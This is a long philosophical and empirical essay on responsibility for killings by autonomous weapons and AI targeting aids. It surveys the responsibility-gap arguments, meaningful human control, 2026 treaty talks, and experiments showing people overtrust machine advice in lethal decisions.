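Suppose an enemy mortar crew sets up beside a clinic with a red crescent on its roof. A drone identifies the crew and detects the symbol, and its governor stops the drone from firing. A lieutenant watching similar pictures from another drone makes the same decision because the blast would kill patients.

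The next night, the clinic's staff move every patient to a sports hall that has no symbol, and both drones record people carrying stretchers inside. If the crew then sets up beside the hall, the governor may allow an attack, because none of its rules mentions stretchers, but the lieutenant still refuses. If the crew returns to the empty clinic, the governor blocks the attack, although the lieutenant no longer has her reason to hold back. So even the governor's correct decision lacked something that the lieutenant's had, because it depended on the symbol rather than on the patients.

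A better machine might pass all these tests. It could notice the stretchers, explain why they matter and change its decision when the patients left. Suppose the mortar crew now drives into an empty field and keeps firing. This machine and the lieutenant would both decide to attack, apparently for the same reasons. Skerker and colleagues would say that the machine wrongs the crew and the lieutenant does not, because only she can feel the weight of taking a life.

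The lieutenant's feeling might affect what she does. She might wait a minute in case the crew surrenders, but engineers could make the machine wait too. If the feeling doesn't change the attack, the machine's decision lacks only her recognition that the people in the field have lives that matter to them. Someone who thinks soldiers owe their enemies this recognition will find the machine's attack worse. But the lieutenant could also fail to give it, by approving the strike from a list without looking at the field.

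## Who is responsible when the system has no mind

After a strike like the one on the teacher's house, people want to know whose fault it was. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave this question without an answer, and he called the result a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. It runs roughly as follows:

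1. Nobody can fairly blame a machine.
2. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had some control over its cause, and knew or should have known that the harm might happen.
3. Some machines cause harm that nobody controlled and nobody should have foreseen.
4. So nobody deserves blame for that harm.

*The Soldier's Share*, Schieman's reply to Sparrow, explains Sparrow's view that an army fights justly only if someone can properly answer for each unjustified killing. Sparrow concludes that armies may not use an autonomous weapon, however good its judgment usually is, if neither the engineers nor the commander nor the machine can answer for what it does.

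Sparrow sees no new ethical problem in self-guided weapons as long as a person selects the targets. His argument is still worth testing on the targeting aid, even though an officer approves every strike, because an officer who accepts the fifth entry on a list has done little to select the target.

### Four people and one strike

At least four people contributed to the strike on the teacher's house. A supplier maintained the phone records, a designer built the aid, a commander decided how the army would use it, and an officer approved the target.

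| | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Could have corrected the entry, but had no say in who used it | Knew that phones change hands, but not that this one had |
| Designer | Decided how much phone records count and what the screen shows | Knew that old records mislead, but had never heard of the teacher |
| Commander | Chose the cut-off, set the pace of work and could have kept the aid out of use | Had test results that showed how often the aid was wrong |
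| Approving officer | Could have refused this strike | Saw an address, a score and an estimate of one death |

The officer had the most control over this strike but knew the least about the evidence behind it. People are usually held responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew, so all four can be blamed even though none of them had both complete control and complete knowledge. Nobody had checked the phone for 180 days. The designer left the date of the record off the screen, the commander hurried the officer, and the officer didn't ask how old the information was. Each of them was somewhat careless, so there is no responsibility gap in this version of the story, and the remaining problem is how to divide the blame among them.

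The case leaves a gap in responsibility only if nobody was careless. Suppose the supplier checks every phone monthly, the fighter sold his the day after a check, and the screen shows the date of the last check. The officer has a drone watch the house overnight, and it films a man of the right age going in, but he is the teacher's brother. The strike still kills the family, and perhaps nobody is at fault. Soldiers have always killed people through honest mistakes, though, and an army that kept its records on index cards could have made this one, so software has little to do with it.

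Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, adopts the philosopher Christian List's definition of a responsibility gap, which separates such mistakes from true gaps. A gap arises when something that can act, but cannot be morally responsible, does something for which no one else is fully responsible, although a normal human who did the same thing would have been fully responsible. The case of the brother doesn't qualify, because a human analyst who trusted a three-week-old record would have been as blameless as the software.

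A different error might leave no one to blame. Suppose the teacher's phone never belonged to a fighter. She visits pupils who are too ill or frightened to come to school, and the aid has learned that people who make short visits to many houses are often couriers for the armed group. The designer tested it on thousands of records, but none belonged to a teacher like her. She carries schoolbooks, and an informant confirms only that she carries packages. A human analyst who had studied her movements would have noticed that she went only to houses with children, always in school hours. If he had listed her anyway, people would rightly have blamed him. But the software had replaced that analysis, so nobody studied her movements.

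This is the strongest case for Matthias and Sparrow. The four people did what their roles seemed to require, and a mistake that would have been blameworthy in a person came from a program, which nobody can blame. Whether this is a responsibility gap depends on whether the program acts at all, which is doubtful, and on whether the people around it are really blameless.

### What commanders answer for

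Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, for ends of its own, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, since soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. Yet people blame both soldiers and their commanders.

Schieman's main example is the case of Steven Green. Green and other US soldiers in Iraq raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had needed a "moral waiver" to enlist him because of his criminal record. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and had written on a form that killing Iraqis was his only interest. His leaders left him on duty. Green's guilt is beyond question, but Schieman argues that his leaders were also to blame, because they had overwhelming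 evidence that he could not kill discriminately.

The leaders' blame in this case doesn't depend on Green's. They would have been at fault for posting him there even if he had been too ill to be responsible for anything. A commander can therefore be at fault for using an unfit machine even though the machine is not at fault. Schieman adds that the stakes in war make a commander's competence a moral matter, along with her knowledge and intentions. He expects autonomous weapons to make that burden heavier, and he is frightened by the prospect that many people will share the blame for wrongful killings by machines.

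The legal doctrine he relies on extends to a program only by analogy, because a program commits no crimes. Under international criminal law, commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A court could still convict a commander for her own conduct, such as knowingly launching an indiscriminate attack, but that would require proof of what she knew.

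Green's leaders also had plenty of warnings. The commander in the case of the home visits had none about teachers. She did have an error rate, though. If a share *e* of approved targets are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* strikes include at least one wrong target is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Even with an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error in 200 strikes is 87%. The commander could not have predicted that the aid would mistake a teacher for a courier, but she could be fairly sure that it would eventually make some fatal error. The premise that nobody should have foreseen the harm is therefore much easier to defend if "the harm" means this particular death than if it means a death of this kind.

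People who build motorways know that drivers will die on them, so foreseeing a death of some kind isn't enough to make her blameworthy. Blame depends on whether the risk was worth taking and whether she did enough to reduce it. For example, she needs a good reason for having removed the analyst who would have looked at the visits.

### Control without supervision

Many critics of autonomous weapons demand *meaningful human control*. Wood (2026) traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who used it when calling on the British government to regulate these weapons. Wood objects that some versions of the demand amount to a ban, because they require a person to supervise a weapon designed to work without supervision.

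Wood argues that people can exercise control in advance. Someone who sets a thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls the temperature of her office even when she isn't there to adjust the heating. Suppose the thermostat learns how warm she feels. When she wears a thick sweater, it cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The thermostat didn't respond to the moral reason she had to keep the room warm. In Wood's view, she still controlled it, and she was the one who forgot about her colleague.

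A commander can similarly limit where, when and against what a weapon may operate. She might send one to attack tanks in a particular valley for 40 minutes, after scouts have reported that the farmers have left. Wood calls such a weapon *will-extending*, because it carries out a decision she has made. He contrasts it with a *will-offloading* system, which replaces human decisions. He assumes throughout that armies act in good faith and try to obey the law.

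How much limits on area and time protect people depends on what is inside the area. In an empty valley, a weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank may destroy the tractor. In a city, the same limits would leave the teacher's house exposed, and the commander would be relying on the classifier to tell civilian objects from military ones. She is responsible in both places, but her limits do much to protect people only in the valley.

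Wood also points out that a person who must press a button before a weapon fires may understand neither the machine nor the situation well enough to control the weapon. The commander who chose the valley could therefore have more control over an unsupervised weapon than the hurried officer has over a targeting aid. If a person must approve each strike, investigators can identify who approved a mistaken one, but that person may have been the least able to prevent it.

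### Sharing responsibility, and assigning it without fault

Sharing blame among four people does not reduce each person's part to a quarter. If two guards both fall asleep, each is as guilty as if the other had stayed awake. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, a study of moral agency in international relations, cites a complaint by the political scientist Michael Barnett that guilty parties "democratize" blame, naming so many others that their own part shrinks to almost nothing. Erskine replies that responsibility need not shrink when people share it. She thinks sharing it with a machine is the worse error. The officer feels that the software bears part of the responsibility, but software without a mind cannot bear any of it.

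In 2016, Floridi proposed *faultless responsibility* for harms that arise from many contributions, none of which is clearly wrong. Under this approach, everyone who helped to cause such a harm is responsible for it by default, whatever they intended. One of his models is strict liability, the legal rule that can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took every care. In the case of the home visits, the supplier, designer, commander and officer would all have to answer for the teacher's death. Each would then have an interest in preventing another such death, and none could escape responsibility by proving that he had followed procedure.

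Floridi's rule closes the gap only if responsibility can mean something other than blame. The rule can determine who must pay, explain and improve. But because it ignores fault, it can't identify someone who deserves condemnation, which is what Sparrow wants. It would be unjust to imprison the officer for a mistake he could not have avoided.

Faultless responsibility is easier to accept for organisations, which can pay compensation without going to prison. Erskine argues that most states are moral agents because they can deliberate, reflect on what they do and act on the result. She says the same of some organisations of states, such as NATO and the African Union. She excludes failed states, as well as the G7 and "coalitions of the willing", which lack formal procedures for reaching a decision as a body. She calls states *institutional* moral agents and people *flesh-and-blood* ones. Machines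 would be *synthetic* moral agents if they qualified, but none do, because none has what she calls reflexive autonomy. For now she regards them as tools of the people and states that use them.

If Erskine is right, a state could be at fault for the teacher's death even if no individual was, so it may be too soon to conclude that nobody deserves blame. One ministry bought the aid, another cut the number of analysts, and the army raised the number of strikes. Each decision may have been defensible given what its makers knew, but the state had all the information and the authority to combine it, and failed to do so. Sceptics about group agency will say this only describes several officials who should have talked to one another. Even they can accept that the state owes the family's relatives an explanation and compensation.

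A state cannot feel remorse, which is a problem for anyone who agrees with Himma that blame makes sense only for beings that can feel shame. But it can change its rules, and those changes can last after everyone involved has retired. Erskine also warns that governments may defer to software as readily as individuals do, including when they decide whether to go to war. A government that did so would weaken the institution that is supposed to take responsibility for everyone else.

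### Being able to do wrong and being responsible

Semler's distinction between two types of moral agent lets us ask whether the machine can do wrong even if, as we have accepted so far, nobody can fairly blame it. A *deontic moral agent* can act rightly or wrongly, and a *responsible moral agent* can also deserve blame or praise. All responsible agents are deontic agents, but Semler thinks some deontic agents can do wrong without ever being responsible for it.

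One example is Lennie, the man with a severe cognitive impairment in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. He kills animals and eventually a person without meaning to, and he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Other examples are older children, and psychopaths if they know which actions are wrong but cannot appreciate why that matters. In each case, Semler thinks it would be equally strange to say that nothing wrong had happened or to assign full responsibility.

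The two types require different abilities.

| | Intentional action | Moral concepts | Responsiveness to moral reasons | Moral understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic moral agent | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Responsible moral agent | Required | Required | Required | Required |

One might object that Lennie and the children are still responsible, but to a lesser degree. Semler answers that responsibility comes in degrees, unlike being open to moral judgment. She imagines a man who is coerced into stealing a colleague's dog. He isn't responsible, yet the theft was wrong. If a single act can be wrong without anyone being responsible for it, there could be agents whose acts are all like that.

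That last step is weaker than the others. The dog thief is a normal adult, and people may call his act wrong partly because they know he is usually capable of doing better. Semler thinks it implausible that an agent should need the capacity for responsibility, which is more sophisticated, before it can use the simpler one. Her examples of Lennie and of older children are stronger evidence here, since neither depends on what a normal adult would have done.

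Another objection is that adults call a child's behaviour wrong only to teach her. Semler points out that people also call it wrong when the child isn't listening, and that they call the behaviour of psychopaths wrong even though they have no hope of teaching them.

Floridi and Sanders also separate the source of a wrong from the bearer of blame, and Semler notes the similarity. But they call a source of harm "accountable" even when it is blameless, whereas Semler uses the word for agents that deserve blame. The more important difference is that Semler thinks an action can be morally wrong only if it flows in some sense from the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. She compares definitions based only on results to blaming a patch of ice for a pedestrian's injured back.

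Her distinction therefore allows for a wrongdoer that nobody can blame, and even one that feels nothing, since she denies that beliefs and desires need to feel like anything, but the wrongdoer must still have a mind. The basic targeting aid has no moral concepts, and probably no beliefs, so it can no more do wrong than the ice can. Semler reaches a similar conclusion about the language models and learning systems available when she submitted her thesis in January 2025. She argues that they lacked mental states, whether beliefs have to be real inner states or, as on Dennett's view, only useful descriptions. Her argument about usefulness may soon be outdated, because how useful it is to describe a system as a believer depends on what the system can do.

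Semler imagines a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security. If the giraffe takes some money, it hasn't done anything wrong that someone else must take the blame for. The manager's decision was wrong, and the manager can answer for it. But if a child were in charge of distributing welfare benefits and did it unfairly, nobody would be responsible for that wrong, even though whoever appointed the child would have to answer for the appointment. On this view, oddly, today's targeting aids don't open a true responsibility gap, but a future machine would if it understood the word "wrong" without being able to respond to moral reasons.

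The teacher's relatives may find little comfort in this, but they can still say that someone wronged her even if the aid is not a wrongdoer. The officer did, by ordering an attack on a civilian. In the case of the home visits he had a good excuse, much as the nurse with the mislabelled vial did, but he needed one only because he had done wrong.

Semler also objects to delegation for a reason that doesn't depend on responsibility gaps. She argues that handing moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even when their output is accurate, because it replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. Like the right-reasons objection, this may also apply to an officer who approves everything on the list.

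Philosophers also distinguish several kinds of responsibility. Gary Watson separates *attributability*, which concerns whether an action expresses what the agent is like or values, from *accountability*, which concerns blame. David Shoemaker adds *answerability*, which concerns whether it makes sense to ask the agent for its reasons. Semler allows that the weaker kinds might apply to agents that cannot deserve blame, and Daniel Tigard uses similar distinctions to argue that people can hold machines responsible in some ways but not in others. Even the weaker kinds fit a classifier poorly, since it has no values to express and cannot say why it listed the teacher. A language model can at least reply when asked for its reasons. To count as answerable, it would have to give the considerations that actually produced its recommendation, and researchers would need to test whether it had done so.

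### Whether the word "agent" lets people escape blame

Véliz and Johnson both worry that calling machines agents will help people avoid responsibility. Erskine thinks this is already happening, whatever people call the machines. She describes the Super aEgis II, a robotic gun turret that its makers tested in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. It can find and track a target alone, but an operator has to type a password and then give a manual command before it fires. Even with these controls, an operator who tends to accept whatever target the turret selects may come to see herself as following its instructions. Erskine fears that machines will become "our scapegoats" in this way.

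Some engineers hope to solve the problem by building moral machines. Erskine replies, much as Bellaby does, that a machine with enough autonomy to be a moral agent could also choose to break the rules of war, as people do.

Floridi and Sanders would answer that naming the machine as a source of harm makes it easier to correct. They have a point, because an inquiry that looks only for a guilty person may end with a tired officer punished and the classifier unchanged. The next teacher who visits her pupils at home would then be in the same danger. Air accident investigators avoid this problem by looking for causes, so as to prevent further crashes, and leaving blame to others. They can report that a sensor failed without deciding whether anyone deserves punishment.

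But those investigators do it without calling the sensor an agent, and Brey's term "moral factor" would serve the same purpose for the aid. Wood even writes of a system's "action-outputs" instead of its actions, though he expects to slip. It would be simpler for every finding about the software to also mention a person or institution. "The aid misidentified the teacher" may be true, but it suggests that there is nothing more to investigate. "The army relied on an aid that nobody had tested on people who make home visits" covers the same error and also shows who could have caught it.

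### The rules in late 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main US policy is a Defense Department directive, whose 2023 version, quoted by Wood, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand a weapon readily, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it leaves open how much judgment is "appropriate".

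The Pentagon's definitions of "autonomous weapons" are also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating them, when nobody could agree on what the term meant. Meanwhile, Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported on 30 September that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, intended to create a command for autonomous warfare. It would be the 12th of the combatant commands, the top-level organisations that run US military operations.

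The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. A five-day review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the member states instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

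Support for rules was broad, but the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Brazil and six other countries had formally proposed negotiations. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

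The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would address the cause of the responsibility gap, since the argument for the gap depends on machines whose behaviour nobody could have foreseen. It would do less in the case of the teacher's house, because a targeting aid is not an autonomous weapon as long as an officer approves each strike, however briefly he looks at the file.

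## How people judge machines and defer to them

Philosophers often support their views of machines with claims about how people behave. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that people "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible robot, while Véliz and Johnson fear that people will be too willing to let machines take the blame. Critics of targeting aids suspect that officers who can overrule a system's recommendations seldom do. Researchers have started to test such claims in experiments.

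### Blame for a robot pilot

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based an experiment on one of Sparrow's examples. Participants read about a war in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. During the mission, the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

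The final sample had 307 people: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths. Kneer and Christen asked separately about causal responsibility (having caused the deaths) and moral responsibility, so that participants would not confuse the two.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a human or a robot was flying. They held the human pilot much more morally responsible than the robot, by 1.22 standard deviations in Germany, 0.80 in Japan and 0.62 in the United States. But the robot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from the midpoint in Japan. Sparrow's prediction was therefore wrong about these participants, who were willing to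 hold a machine morally responsible.

Participants held the general more morally responsible when the pilot was a robot, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations in the three countries. American and German participants clearly held him responsible for the robot's crime but not for the human pilot's, while Japanese participants held him responsible for both. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human team and the mixed one. The questions did not force this result, since participants rated the pilot and the general separately and could have given both a low score.

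These results suggest that a commander cannot expect to escape blame by sending a machine. Kneer and Christen nevertheless write that people partly absolve humans higher in the chain of command. Their data support only the narrower claim that participants held the general who sent the robot less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. An air force that replaced its pilots with machines would remove the people the public blames most, though its generals would get more blame than before.

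Kneer and Christen point out that earlier experiments gave mixed results. Shank and DeSanti used real cases in which AI had broken moral norms, and found that people judged the AI less harshly than they judged humans. Malle and colleagues, among others, found that people blamed machines as much as humans or more. Feier and colleagues found that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to a person. That seems to conflict with the higher ratings for General Smith. The explanation may be that Kneer and Christen asked only about responsibility, and people can hold someone responsible without wanting to punish him.

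Kneer and Christen wanted to test a theory about punishment, but they did not ask participants whether anyone should be punished. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots could create a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish somebody for a harm although nobody deserves it. He feared that people would look for scapegoats, or lose trust in the law if courts refused to punish anyone. Kneer and Christen think their results support his claim that people want retribution. The ratings are some evidence for it, but a participant might hold General Smith responsible and want him only to explain himself and ground the aircraft.

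### What the ratings can settle

Kneer and Christen offer two possible explanations for why people blamed the robot. People may wrongly believe that such a system has malicious intentions or knowingly takes risks. Or they may treat it as though it had intentions, without believing that it does, because that makes its behaviour easier to understand. If the first explanation is right, their blame rests on a factual mistake, but if the second is right, it is unclear whether they blame the robot at all.

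The scenario made both responses more likely by telling participants that EMEX2 made its own decisions. Anyone who took this literally was judging an imaginary machine closer to a full AI mind than to software that ranks houses. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how much people would blame the classifier that listed the teacher's house, especially with an officer there to approve the strike. A useful follow-up would be to explain to participants how the system produced its output and then ask for their ratings again. If the ratings fell sharply, the original blame probably came from a misunderstanding.

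Kneer and Christen also acknowledge that they used a single scenario and that all three countries are rich, industrialised democracies with educated populations. They add that each participant saw only one version of the story, and that people who rated both pilots might notice they were treating them differently and adjust their answers.

Even a perfect survey could not show that a machine *deserves* blame, because most people could be wrong about it. Surveys are more relevant to philosophers who appeal to ordinary ways of thinking. Himma bases his consciousness requirement on the ordinary meaning of moral agency, so he would have a problem if many people sincerely held a machine morally responsible while believing that it felt nothing. Kneer and Christen's experiment does not show this, because they did not ask whether participants thought EMEX2 was conscious. Behdadi and Munthe, who focus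 on practices of holding one another responsible, could use the ratings to describe what people do now, but they would still need an argument about whether people should continue.

Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the desire for retribution cannot justify punishment when a robot causes harm and no one is a clear candidate for blame. He uses a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it comes from. He compares retributive intuitions to implicit biases and thinks people should take responsibility for having such intuitions. If he is right, public anger after the strike on the teacher who made home visits would not be evidence against the officer, and investigators would have to look at what he knew and what he could have done.

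### A robot that disagrees at random

Researchers can study deference more directly than blame by giving people advice and recording whether they change their minds. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) did this with a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

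The researchers wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, which meant refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

The robot introduced itself as fallible and left the final decision to the participant. It did not process the photographs; the researchers had programmed it to disagree with half of each participant's answers, whether or not they were correct. They ran the experiment twice, first with students in a laboratory and then with American adults online.

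| | 135 students | 423 online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants gave way in most disagreements. They also reversed their decisions about whether to kill in 61.9% of these cases in the laboratory and 66.7% online. This made them less accurate because their own judgment was better than the robot's. If someone is right 72% of the time, a machine that contradicts her at random will be right in only about 28% of their disagreements. After the robot disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than chance.

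Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement gave them no information. An officer who already suspects that a fighter lives in the teacher's house could likewise become more certain when he sees the house on the list.

The robot persuaded people even when it did not look human. In the laboratory, a life-sized machine with a moving face and hands had no more influence than an animated version on a screen. In Holbrook and colleagues' online comparison, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the animated figure, 68.9% with a talking device, and 65.1% with a similar device that displayed its verdicts in a text box. Most of the effect therefore remained with the text box, the version that looks most like a targeting aid. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent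 deferred to it more, and the online group, on average, rated it better at the task than themselves.

It is debatable how unreasonable this was. Someone who isn't sure what she saw and thinks her partner is more accurate should often change her answer. In the laboratory, participants who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who didn't. Nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. Their mistake was to assume, without evidence, that it was competent. An officer who never learns who died in the strikes he approved could make the same mistake for years.

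Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend repeating the work with people who have relevant expertise. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer to a machine more than to a confident colleague. Somewhat reassuringly, participants were less willing to change their answer from civilians to enemies than the reverse, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill on the robot's advice.

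### Who follows bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared machines with human advisers in a survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. Participants read that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

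Participants were most likely to change their answers on the advice of a well-trained human analyst. But when the human and the algorithm were both still in training, participants followed the algorithm more.

Deference also depended on how much people knew about AI. After advice from the algorithm, participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who were better at the task changed their answers less often. Those who had identified every aircraft correctly in five practice rounds did so 18% of the time after advice from the algorithm, compared with more than 25% for those who had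 identified none.

These figures count a change from a wrong answer to a right one the same as the reverse, so they measure how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them. They are much lower than the figures from the drone experiment partly because they include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to change anything.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they looked at how often participants followed incorrect advice from the algorithm in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. After adjusting for factors including age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI,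 they estimated that cadets did so 8.3% of the time and the survey group 18.2%.

The cadets also rightly gave more weight to extensively tested advisers, changing their answers almost twice as often in response to them. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets. Members of the public in the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

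Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited completed the survey. The cadets took it in 2025, three years after the public did, and had probably seen much more of AI by then. They were also better at recognising the aircraft. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public was right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this difference, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

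Kahn and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

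In their own experiment, they report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more than the share in which either group accepted incorrect advice. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easier rounds with advice from the algorithm. This suggests that it includes rounds in which participants already agreed with the advice and kept their answer. If so, it greatly exaggerates how often participants distrusted the algorithm.

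Serving officers who have worked with a targeting aid for months could be more or less sceptical of it than cadets are. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people wrongly defer more often to a consistently accurate system than to one whose accuracy varies. Improving a targeting aid could therefore make officers less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

Taking the aid away might not restore their independence either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people relied too much on a biased AI system. In the third, participants made no fewer errors once they had to work without the system, and they carried its bias over to ambiguous cases. An officer who had spent months approving houses because of old phone records might still give those records too much weight when working alone.

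People seem to be more guarded about moral advice. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), participants making military ethical decisions received advice from a robot or a human. Those with the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly. Those who took its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. But people's explanations of their own choices may leave out some of what influenced them, and the participants in the drone experiment might have given sensible explanations too.

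If people trust machines more on facts than on morals, they might not be suspicious of a targeting aid, because its output looks factual. An officer who would never ask a computer how many civilian lives a fighter is worth may still accept that a house with a score of 83 belongs on the target list, even though whoever set the cut-off at 80 has already made part of that moral judgment for him.

### When approval becomes a formality

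Requiring an officer to approve every strike can provide very little protection against mistakes. Suppose a targeting aid recommends 100 targets, ten of them by mistake. The table compares having no officer, a careful officer and a hurried one.

| | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Strikes | Strikes on wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No officer | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100 | 10 (10%) |
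| Careful officer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 83 | 2 (2.4%) |
| Hurried officer | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 90 | 9 (10%) |

The hurried officer rejects ten recommendations, but he rejects right and wrong targets at the same rate, so he reduces the number of strikes without making them more accurate. His rejections might still look like real oversight in an official report. Approval improves accuracy only if the officer is more likely to reject a wrong target than a right one. An army could measure this in exercises by adding files with known errors to the list and counting how many its officers caught.

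If officers caught hardly any of the aid's mistakes, the aid and the officer together would choose targets much as an autonomous weapon with the same classifier would. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, describes agency in war as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum, with more human choice at one end and more machine choice at the other. On that view, a targeting aid can move towards the autonomous end without any change to its software, for example if a commander doubles the number of files each officer has to review.

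Human approval would still make a difference, because an officer who has approved a thousand strikes can refuse the next one, while nobody can refuse a strike by an unsupervised weapon. But being able to refuse matters little if the officer has no time to find a reason to, as in the 20-second checks that Israeli officers alleged were made on Lavender's targets.

Deference also affects Sullins's test of freedom from direct control. If the officer approves whatever appears on his screen, his approval is a less convincing reason to fail the aid. His deference gives the aid more influence over who dies, but it does not give a classifier moral concepts, so the aid still fails the tests that concern what it can understand.

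The experiments have clearer consequences for the people in charge. A commander who knows that people often defer to a machine, even one that gives random answers, should expect a hurried officer to miss some errors. If she sets a pace that leaves him no time to check, she cannot defend herself by saying she relied on him to catch them.

She could also change when he sees the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced people's overtrust in AI by making them think harder about their choices. They suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only to those who ask. In the teacher's case, an analyst would study the house and write down his own conclusion before he saw the score of 83. This would take longer, so an army that had bought the aid for its speed would have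 to accept fewer strikes or hire more analysts.
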